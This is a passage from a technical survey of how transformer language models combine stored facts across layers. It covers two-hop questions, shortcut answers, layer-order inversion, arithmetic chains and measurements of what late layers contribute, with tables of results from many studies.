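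Shi then added a training objective that makes a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of X" produce the vector the model normally has when it reads the country's name. Balesni and colleagues had tried objectives that targeted the output word and the input embedding instead. On their test with one invented and one natural fact, Shi's objective raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 17% to 49% without any two-hop training questions. The model reached 67% when the question named the real entity.

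Looped networks can also produce an intermediate result in a form that the next loop cannot easily use. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that the bridge entity was often readable after the first loop, but its vector did not match the token embedding that the next loop would normally receive. Inserting that embedding, without further training, almost closed the gap between practised and unpractised facts.

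### Returning late results to earlier layers

*Back Attention* traces failures on questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" to the model reading the bridge entity (here, Mozart's mother) late. On 42.4% of 568 such questions about people, Llama 2 7B preferred the bridge entity to the correct answer. When it failed, the last token drew heavily on the bridge entity's position around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers contained some facts for the second hop, but reading the position that late raised the mother's score more than her husband's.

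The proposed remedy lets a lower layer read the states of higher layers before the model runs again. The researchers added this step at layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained it on several datasets. These are the accuracies on two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
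| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

The gains are large, but some of the improvement could come from practice on the dataset, because the table compares models before and after additional training. A fair control would train the same number of added parameters without access to higher layers. An arithmetic test with the older Llama 7B offers a partial control. Adding the step at layer 6 raised accuracy from 67.1% to 93.2%, and the benefit shrank steadily at higher layers, where the returned information has fewer layers left to pass through.

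Back attention also gives the model more serial steps. In models trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers, it raised the accuracy of a one-layer model from 83.8% to 93.8%, about the same as the 92.5% of an ordinary two-layer model. Its success therefore doesn't show whether facts fail to combine because the model has too few layers or because the facts are stored in the wrong layers. The same is true of back-patching.

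### Too few layers, misplaced facts or too little practice

Weight sharing provides good evidence that a shortage of layers does not explain the failure to combine facts. Wang and colleagues' network had eight layers with or without sharing. Sharing roughly halved the number of separate weights in those layers, yet the network could then combine facts it could not combine before.

Newer models also seem to have enough layers to combine facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. From memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, although they knew every fact. The comparison is not exact, because a lookup in the prompt may take fewer layers than a lookup in the weights. Having the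 facts in the prompt also doesn't always help. On synthetic graphs, the same models correctly named a node two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the experiment that best separates the three explanations. The researchers continued training only layer 5 and above of a trained eight-layer network, using facts it had seen only individually. They presented the entity and the relation as internal vectors instead of words. The training added no layers and included no two-hop questions, but the network became much better at combining facts it had previously failed to combine.

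A shortage of layers can't explain that result. It also shows that complete two-hop examples are not strictly necessary, though the exercise is close to practising the second half of one. The upper layers needed to learn to produce each fact in response to an internal representation of the entity. In ordinary training, they learn this from two-hop questions, so too little practice would cause the storage problem rather than compete with it as an explanation.

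This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues' attempt to put the facts in the right order failed. The upper layers of their model were the right place for Hay's birthplace, but they learned it from questions that named Hay and may not have learned to retrieve it from the vector that the model forms for "Russ's spouse".

One of Shi's results seems to contradict the storage account. When the new fact was the second hop, ordinary fine-tuning gave 81% to 89% accuracy without any two-hop practice. But Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each edited question, with 40 passes through the data, so the models may simply have been repeating the answer they had just learned. Models did repeat the new entity when the new fact was the first hop, where it made up 25% to 56% of the wrong answers.

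Shi's results also show that extra practice can have limited benefit. Training on practice questions written by another language model gave 27% to 34% accuracy on questions with a new first hop, about the same as the 30% from ordinary fine-tuning. Correcting the form of the bridge entity gave 62% to 71%. The second fact was already usable in those questions, so the model lacked a readable bridge entity, whereas the small networks had a readable bridge entity but lacked the second fact in their upper layers.

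## Answers reached without step-by-step hops

Even when a model knows both facts in a two-hop question, it may answer correctly by using a memorised link between the first entity and the answer instead of going from one fact to the other. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games. But her name often appears near "United States" in ordinary text, so a model could answer correctly without using the year.

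A model can also get the right answer by guessing a frequent one. Qwen 2 72B correctly named Albert Einstein as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born (1921). It also named Einstein when the prompt was only "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", so it may have just picked a famous physicist.

A model may also process several intermediate answers at once. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) ask for the first letter of the colour of a banana. A model could activate "yellow", "brown" and "green" together and map them to the letters y, b and g, without ever settling on one colour.

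### Questions built to exclude shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to rule out memorised links and guesses. They made questions from pairs of Wikidata facts, then searched about 4.8 billion documents for the first entity and the answer, under every name Wikidata lists for them. They discarded a question if both appeared in the same document. The documents came from six public training corpora, since most developers don't release their training data.

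They also removed questions with a more direct link between the two ends. The Johansson question fails this test because the United States is also the country of her birth. Some names, such as "University of Washington", reveal the bridge entity. The researchers therefore had two language models guess the country from the name alone and dropped the question if either guessed correctly. This left 7,232 questions.

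A model's score covered only questions for which it could supply both facts. The score excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity first, as well as questions the model could still answer with the first entity or the whole first hop deleted.

The researchers tested 41 models. These are the success rates of the two best:

| Model | All questions | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
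|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it got 92.8% of all questions right.

The overall rates mostly reflect the make-up of the dataset, because 6,975 of the questions go through a year and only 166 through a country. Among the country questions, the answer is a national anthem in 123 and a country's numeric code in 36. The high rate is good evidence that models can combine facts without a memorised link, but only for a few kinds of fact.

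Yang and colleagues speculate that models see facts about countries in combination more often during pretraining. That would fit the storage account, since models would then have had more practice recalling a country's anthem as a second hop. Undetected co-occurrences are a less likely explanation, because when the researchers also removed country questions whose two ends appeared together in Google Search results, success fell by an average of only about 3% of its previous value in the five models with enough questions left.

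Average success was about three times as high on a dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no precautions against shortcuts.

### Final answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model resolves the hops in order, the bridge entities should become readable before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu and colleagues) tested this on two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists the intermediate facts for each question. The models were GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3 8B, which has 32. The main analysis covered the questions for which the model answered both the full question and every hop correctly, which left 1,214 questions for Llama 3 8B and 408 for GPT-J.

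The researchers applied Patchscopes at two positions, the end of the first entity's name and the last token of the question. For each entity, they recorded the earliest layer at which the generated text named it. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the first entity's name, with the final answer, read at the last token, in Llama 3 8B:

| Hops | Mean layer, first bridge entity | Mean layer, final answer | Answer earlier | Answer earlier or at the same layer |
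|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% | 59% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% | 80% |

The percentages are shares of the questions for which Patchscopes could find both entities (258, 185 and 116 for the three lengths). The paper's statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is true of the averages, but in more than a third of individual two-hop questions the answer was readable first.

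At the last token alone, the entities in four-hop questions appeared in reverse order. The answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, the third bridge entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

The results for GPT-J are weaker, and it had only 42 four-hop questions. In those, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5, so the same comparison of averages shows no inversion.

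Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction. At the position of the first entity, MLPs retrieve related entities from layer to layer, much as in the sequential pathway. Later tokens also retrieve entities, using all the text before them. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" could together evoke Yoko Ono at the last token before any position has identified Lennon. Attention in deeper layers then picks out the information relevant to the answer. In simplified notation, the probability of a correct answer to a question with $n$ hops is

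$$P_{\text{correct}} \approx c\,(h_1 h_2 \cdots h_n) + d\,a + \ldots$$

The first term is the hop-by-hop route, where $c$ is the probability that the model takes this route and $h_i$ is the probability that hop $i$ succeeds. The second term is direct recall, where $d$ is the probability that the model uses it and $a$ is the probability that the recalled answer is right. The dots stand for all other routes. The product of the $h_i$ shrinks as hops are added. If each hop succeeded 80% of the time, the product would be 64% for two hops and 41% for four. Direct recall has no such product, so it should matter more in longer questions, which matches the table. But Liu and colleagues did not estimate any of these probabilities, so the equation is only their hypothesis.

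### Whether the model uses an early answer

An answer that Patchscopes can read at layer 4 may have no influence on the model's output. Liu and colleagues tested for this influence by adding noise to the first entity's embedding, saving the resulting activations, and pasting them one at a time into a normal run. They measured how much each replacement lowered the probability of the correct answer.

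In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens had more effect than replacing them at the first entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing states at the last tokens had much less effect than at the first entity. The causal evidence for direct recall is therefore strongest in GPT-J, but the inversion is clearest in Llama 3 8B. The test also replaces a whole activation, which contains much more than a possible early answer.

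Information can be easy to read from a layer where changing it does almost nothing, as a study of a different task shows. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play both sides of research-planning conversations between people with different levels of expertise. A probe could best identify the partner's level at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% by chance. Inserting the difference between two levels at that layer produced 1% of the full effect on the model's final state, compared with 86% at layer 36. The study covered only one model and 28 synthetic conversations.

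Decoders may also detect a bridge entity several layers after the model starts using it. The logit lens can miss an entity that is not yet in the output layer's format, and Patchscopes finds one only if the model can put the vector into words. The model could then seem to reach the answer before the bridge entity, even though it computed the bridge entity first.

Early layers have the opposite problem. Patchscopes may produce nearly random text there that happens to name a common city or country. To check for this, Liu and colleagues tried two versions of a filter that kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. In four-hop questions, the answer appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity without the filter, but only 0.2 layers before it with one version and 0.8 with the other. These gaps are too small to show which entity the model computed first.

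The question may also suggest common answers. If it asks for a capital city, the last token could evoke a few famous capitals, one of which might be right. Liu and colleagues required correct answers to every hop, but this does not exclude questions a model could have guessed. Their results are good evidence that the final answer is often readable early in long questions, but much weaker evidence that models skip the hops.

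### Several candidates at once, or none

Shalev and colleagues studied 6,547 questions about the birthplaces of celebrities, such as the calling code of the country where a person was born. They used the logit lens to score 117 countries at each layer of four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They then tested whether a linear formula could predict the scores of the final answers from the country scores:

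$$\vec{A}_2 = Q_2\,\vec{A}_1$$

Here $\vec{A}_1$ holds the scores of the countries in a middle layer, and $\vec{A}_2$ holds the scores of the possible answers in the last layer. The matrix $Q_2$ depends on the type of question but not on the person. From about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, the formula explained more than half of the variance in the final scores on average. It explained 86% for the first digit of the calling code in Llama 2 13B.

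Models could answer most of these questions from memorised links between the person and the answer. Yang and colleagues checked the source dataset and found that the two appeared together in a single public corpus for 85% of questions. Shalev and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing 100 invented names, which no text could have linked to an answer. A formula fitted to real celebrities still explained 61% of the variance for calling codes and more than 30% on average for the invented names.

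The study does not show that the country scores cause the answer scores, as its authors acknowledge. An Italian-sounding name might separately raise the scores of Italy and its calling code. If the candidate countries do lead to the answers, the model still uses a depth of two. It does several second lookups in parallel, which takes more width, but each still depends on a first lookup.

Some two-hop answers show no sign of an intermediate result. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B ten examples of a task and then a new input. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the logit lens showed the English opposite in the middle layers. For "bogus", for example, "authentic" should appear before "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear.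 Most examples either clearly showed an intermediate result or clearly didn't, and whether one appeared was only weakly related to accuracy on the task.

For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single fixed shift that would take each input's embedding to the output vector of its answer. The better the shift worked, the weaker the signs of an intermediate answer ($r^2$ = 0.65 across tasks). This suggests that the model had learned some two-step relations as one relation, with a used depth of one. The logit lens could have missed intermediate answers stored in another form, although Patchscopes gave similar results.

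### Arithmetic without intermediate results

Arithmetic is a useful test because a model can't have memorised the answer to every problem. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on chains of up to five additions and subtractions. The model had to give the final value immediately.

When the equations always appeared in the order needed to solve them, the network learned to compute the chain step by step. It was 100% accurate on problems with up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven. When the researchers let it attend only to tokens in the current step, it failed completely. It recovered quickly once they let it attend to the previous step too.

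When the training data had the equations in shuffled order, accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%. Accuracy depended heavily on whether a problem subtracted a variable. Take these two problems:

- $a = 6 + 2$, $b = a - 3$, $c = 4 + b$. The answer is $6 + 2 - 3 + 4 = 9$.
- $a = 6 + 2$, $b = 3 - a$, $c = 4 + b$. The answer is $4 + 3 - 6 - 2 = -1$.

In the first problem, a model can add the numbers with their signs as written, in any order and without finding $a$ or $b$. In the second, subtracting $a$ reverses the signs of 6 and 2, so this shortcut fails. On five-step problems with the equations listed in calculation order, the network trained on shuffled equations was 92% accurate when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

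Subtracting a variable probably isn't much harder in itself, because the performance of the network that had learned to go step by step varied only slightly with the number of such equations. The second problem also doesn't strictly require a chain. Each number's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of later equations subtract a variable, which a transformer could in principle work out in parallel. The network that relied on a shortcut had not learned this more general one.

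Large language models from 2024 showed the same weakness when they had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such equations. Lin and colleagues did not examine GPT-4o's internals, so the evidence that it used a shortcut is indirect. Still, the number of steps in a problem is a poor measure of how many serial steps a model takes to solve it.

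### Tests that separate a chain from a shortcut

If a model uses the bridge entity, swapping it for another should change the answer to match. This happened when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. Shi tested models that had learned a new first fact and could use it in 51% to 53% of two-hop questions. Putting the old entity back at the bridge position reduced this to between 12% and 31%, so many of the successes depended on the state at that position. The models may have reached the remaining answers another way, or the swap may have been incomplete.

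A swapped vector could carry more than the bridge entity, including part of the answer. A good control is to insert a vector for the same entity from a different context, which should not change the answer if the vector carries only the entity. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used this control on ten-hop chains in a network that repeats its layers. Changing an intermediate entity affected the rest of the chain, but inserting the same entity reached through different relations preserved the original answer in at least 98% of cases. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a similar replacement worked better over training as the network's accuracy on new combinations rose.

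Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to arithmetic by changing the inputs while keeping an intermediate result fixed. For example, $a = 4 + 6$, $d = a + 5$ and $a = 4 + 1$, $d = a + 10$ both give $d = 15$. In the network that had learned to work step by step, swapping activations between such problems had little effect after the point where it had computed $d$. There would be no reason to expect this pattern in a network that adds up the individual numbers.

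Swaps show that a model can use a bridge entity, but a strong intervention may override a shortcut the model would normally take. Researchers can test a model without intervening by asking about new combinations of facts. Some combinations use invented facts, such as the programmer whose favourite language is Scala. Researchers can also find new combinations for OLMo 7B, because its developers have released its training text in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training, could not guess the answer, and had never seen the first entity and the answer in the same training sequence. The model answered 13 of them correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. The numbers are small, but a memorised link between the first entity and the answer can't explain these answers.

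Deleting parts of the question is the easiest test, because it works on commercial models whose activations are not public. If the answer stays the same without the first entity, it may be a guess. The test can be too strict, since Qwen 2 72B could recall that Balke was born in 1921 and may have used that year even though Einstein was also its default answer. It can also be too lenient, because a model that has memorised a link from a person's name to the answer can't use that link once the name is deleted. To exclude those links, Yang and colleagues had to search the 4.8 billion documents.

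## What the second half of the layers contributes

Csordás and colleagues measured every layer on the same text to see how the stack divides its work. They mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and found that several measures change near the middle. Above that point, layers mostly adjust the prediction of the next token and make little use of one another's results. If that is right, the model has about 40 layers for chained reasoning, which is still more than enough for a few hops.

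### How much each layer writes

The simplest measure compares the length of the vector that a layer adds with the length of the residual stream that it reads:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l \rVert_2}$$

A high value means the layer changes the stream a lot. In Llama 3.1 70B, the value stays fairly steady through the first half, drops around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention.

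Some decline in the relative effect of later layers is expected. Each sublayer normalises its input, so before training all sublayers write vectors of about the same length. The residual stream gets longer as these vectors add up, so a late layer has to write a longer vector to have the same relative effect. Training could offset this with larger weights in later layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages it. The growth of the stream explains a gradual decline better than a sharp drop in the middle.

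The second measure is the cosine similarity between what the layer adds and what is already in the stream:

$$\mathrm{cossim}(a_l + m_l,\, h_l) = \frac{(a_l + m_l)\cdot h_l}{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert_2\,\lVert h_l \rVert_2}$$

A high positive value means the layer strengthens features already present, a negative value means it erases them, and a value near zero suggests it writes something new. The first layer's value is near zero, the next few are mostly positive, and the rest of the first half is mostly negative. Around the middle, where the layers' contributions shrink, the values turn positive. The measure can miss new features, though, because a layer that strengthens an old feature and writes a new one still gets a positive value.

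### Skipping a layer

To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally and then ran it again without layer $s$, passing the layer's input straight to the next one. They compared what each later layer $l$ added in the two runs:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert_2}$$

The bars mark the second run. A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds the same vector with or without layer $s$. A value of 1 means the change is as large as the vector layer $l$ normally adds. The researchers took the highest value over all tokens and prompts.

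Skipping a layer affected later layers strongly if it was in the first half of the model, but only weakly if it was in the second half. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output probabilities. They contribute to the prediction but add few serial steps, like the forty layers that each slightly raise the score of "Yoko".

In another version of the test, the researchers picked a position in the text, skipped a layer there and at all earlier positions, and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Layers in the second half therefore seem to compute few intermediate results that later tokens use. *POP* (2026), a study of speeding up models by removing layers, similarly found that deep layers are essential when a model generates a token but largely redundant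 when it processes the prompt.

The architecture limits this effect because later positions can read a late layer's output only in the few layers above it. The test also keeps the text fixed in both runs, but when a model writes its own text, a late layer can affect everything that follows by changing the next word.

### Refining a prediction

To see what the late layers do for the current token, Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer:

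$$y_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W^{\mathrm{out}}\big)$$

Two comparisons show how close $y_l$ is to the model's final output. The KL divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and high when they differ a lot. The overlap between their five most likely tokens is high when $y_l$ already has most of the final top candidates. In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise near the middle of the network, at about the same layer where the other measures change.

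In other models, the turning point depends heavily on the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models and set a threshold for each. These are the results for the instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as a share of the model's layers:

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity turns positive | Divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap exceeds 0.3 |
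|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By these thresholds, refinement takes up at most the last third of the layers, and perhaps only the last few. The shares are similar across model sizes and no higher in versions that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of thought, which suggests that those models gained from longer text rather than deeper computation per token. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the divergence threshold gave layer 20 on one dataset and layer 1 on another.

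The high figures for the logit lens may partly reflect how Qwen models store information. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that ended just before a word such as "daughter". The logit lens showed family words with high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but later in Qwen 2.5 than in any other model family. A late rise could mean that the model is still computing the answer, or that it already represents the answer in a form the lens can't read.

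In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe one kind of refining, a pattern they call "guess-then-refine", in four models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first adjusts each layer's vector with a learned linear map. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top predicted token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses.

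A tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, so it might produce common words just because they are the best guess when a vector contains little information. To check this, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens that updated on the most common token only a thousandth as often. That token still dominated the early layers, so the pattern probably comes from the model rather than the lens.

The layer at which the correct token became the top prediction depended on the kind of token. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 on average for words such as "the" and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In three-token facts such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

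On multiple-choice questions, the models moved the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of their predictions in the first half of the layers and chose between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues tested this by taking the vector at the answer position in a sentiment question and pasting it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they pasted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they pasted at a late one. This shows that the model has fixed the set of possible answers by the later layers, but the reasoning behind the choice may not happen there, since those layers could be using a result that earlier layers computed at other positions.

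The last few layers can make the prediction less certain. In almost all the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the probability of family words dipped near the end and the distribution became more spread out, perhaps because this gives better-calibrated probabilities. Phi-4-Reasoning was up to 50% accurate on stories with ten relations when the researchers read its answer from a middle layer, but only 10% accurate at the output, where it often predicted a blank line instead. The researchers suspect this was partly because the prompt lacked the chat format the model was trained on.

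### Linear maps between a small and a large model

If late layers mostly refine, a deeper model may do the same work as a shallower one in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the large model's vector at layer $l$ from the small model's vector at layer $m$ on the same text. This took 1,344 maps. The measure was the relative error:

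$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert_2}$$

A high value means that the large model's vector contains much information that no linear map can recover from the small model's vector. Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, so the best matches formed a diagonal. Layer 24 of the large model, for example, would match a layer around 14 of the small one. If the large model had completed the small model's computation in its early layers and then computed something new, its upper layers should have been hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one.

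Low error shows that the two vectors contain much of the same information, but the two models could have computed it in different ways. The error also depends mostly on whatever makes up most of the vector. An intermediate result such as "Lennon" could be a small part of it, so the error might stay low even if the large model computes many such results that the small one lacks.

The diagonal might appear even if the large model took extra serial steps in the middle. Both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same next token, so their first layers should resemble each other and so should their last, and the vectors change gradually in between. The test also covers only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

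*Stretching* has a rival explanation, averaging, in which many similar layers produce separate estimates whose errors partly cancel. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss due to limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, and attributes this to averaging. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) offers a theory of why layers come to behave this way.

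If a model takes many small steps that build on each other, each added layer makes the chain longer, whereas averaging over more layers makes the prediction more accurate without lengthening the chain. The weak dependence between late layers fits averaging better, at least in the upper half. Averaging could also explain why depth helps even when late layers build little on each other. Csordás and colleagues controlled for width in a regression on 132 open models and still found that deeper models performed better.

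### Ten problems, maximum values and missing layers

Most of the Llama results come from ten GSM8K problems. These have written solutions, so few of their tokens should require a long chain of hidden steps. Csordás and colleagues used maximum values because some late layers might matter only in rare, deep computations. Even the maximum effects were small in the second half, which makes the evidence that these layers contribute little more convincing. But a maximum can't capture cases missing from the sample, and a single odd token can make an early layer look more important than it usually is. The paper's separate tests of problem difficulty, which used 20 examples per level, also found no shift towards later layers.

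Skipping a layer gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so a large effect may only mean that they can't handle it. A small effect is also ambiguous, because another layer may supply the same information. To partly avoid this problem, the researchers also removed one layer's output from the input of later layers without letting the change spread further. They found scattered pairs of layers that build directly on each other, sometimes far apart.

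The short contributions and the weak skipping effects are also partly the same finding, because removing a relatively short vector from the stream barely changes the next layers' input. If a late layer's vector is a tenth as long as the stream, removing it turns the stream by less than six degrees. A short vector can still carry an intermediate result that one later layer depends on, and the skipping score would barely reflect its loss if most of that later layer's output stayed the same.

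Shi's experiments on two-hop questions provide direct evidence of chained work in late layers. Qwen2.5-7B still needed to read the bridge entity until about layer 24 of 28.

Removing layers also affects some tasks more than others. *Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025) cites earlier work which found that pruning layers that barely change the residual stream's direction harms reasoning but hardly affects factual recall. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generation, while shallow layers matter most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to given text. A test that scores only the probability of given text could therefore understate what deep layers do.

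Other open models mostly show a similar pattern. Csordás and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in the instruction-tuned 70B model, with a weaker version in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. But in Qwen 3 32B, early layers built little on each other's results from earlier positions, and a single layer, around the 40th of 64, seemed to gather most of the information from those positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping test on models of protein sequences. ESM2 models with 150 million parameters or more also had many late layers that the researchers could skip with little effect on other positions.

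### How training and architecture affect late layers

Weak late layers are partly a product of the standard design. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called the layer effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest model were. (The paper's text gives the share for 12 layers as 0.75, which would be nine.) The 20 extra layers thus added only six effective ones, though they did lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 13.72 to 13.47.

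The proposed cause is the growth of the residual stream, which makes late layers pass on their input almost unchanged. Long training texts, stronger weight decay and a design that activates only part of the network for each token each reduced this growth and made more layers effective. The weight decay result conflicts with the suggestion by Csordás and colleagues that weight decay keeps late layers' contributions small. Both effects may exist, since weight decay limits what late layers add to the residual stream but also limits the growth that makes those additions relatively small.

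Changing how layers connect seems to make a larger difference. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, trained models with about 400 million parameters and made them narrower as they got deeper. They compared the standard design with two others. In Full AttnRes, each layer reads a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs instead of their sum. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several that the model learns to mix. The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the upper three-quarters of the 32-layer models. They give the share of pairs with a skipping score above 0.45 and the share where swapping the two layers changed the loss by more than 15%:

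| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strongly dependent pairs | Order-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |

When Wang and colleagues made models deeper and narrower, the standard design got worse, while the other two designs improved and had many more late layers that relied on each other. Recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use designs related to those two, so measurements on Llama and Qwen may not apply to them. The gain from depth may not carry over to them either, since simplified variants of the two designs did best at 20 and 24 layers and got worse beyond that.

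How much the later layers contribute also depends on the training procedure. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that start shallow and gain layers during training. Skipping late layers hurt these models substantially more than standard models, and predictions from their earlier layers were further from the final output.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, challenge the idea that layers work almost independently. If $g_i(h)$ is everything that layer $i$ adds to the stream, the part of layer $j$'s output that exists only because layer $i$ wrote first is

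$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

For groups of three to six neighbouring layers, they subtracted everything that smaller groups could produce, leaving only what all the layers produce together. They then divided the length of this remainder by the length of the last layer's normal output. In Pythia 6.9B, this ratio rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. It also rose for every group size in the other six models they tested.

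This joint output affects predictions. Deleting it for groups of three layers multiplied the perplexity of Pythia 6.9B by 809, while deleting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. Deleting the joint output had a larger effect than deleting the random vector in all 35 comparisons, though the difference was small in Amber 7B. The values for large groups are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect states that never occur in normal use. For six layers, the calculation combines 64 runs, and all but one leave out at least one layer.

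Most of these figures are averages over the whole stack, so layers in the upper half could still depend only weakly on each other. In Pythia 6.9B, layers 3 to 6 interacted more strongly than any other group of four, and removing them raised perplexity from 19 to about 8,100. Layers 22 to 25 interacted the least, and removing them raised perplexity only to 40. But in Amber 7B, the strongest interactions were between layers 27 and 30 of 32, so in some models the late layers depend on each other more than the early ones do.

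## Whether harder problems use more layers

Few tokens in ordinary text need a long chain of hidden steps, so a model could make little use of its later layers most of the time and still use them for harder problems. If the model takes one step per layer, a ten-step problem should use many more layers than a two-step one. The difference should be smaller if the model merges steps, as small networks learn to do in graph search.

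### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues looked for such a shift by turning their layer-skipping test into a single number. They used the version that measures effects only on later positions, with the dividing point inside the answer. The average effect of skipping layer $l$ on the layers above it is that layer's importance, $e_l$. The *depth score* is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

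$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,e_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l}$$

Suppose a model has four layers with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its depth score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2.0. If a harder problem raises the importance of the last two layers to 4 and 3, the score rises to 34/14, or about 2.4. If every layer becomes twice as important, the score stays at 2.0.

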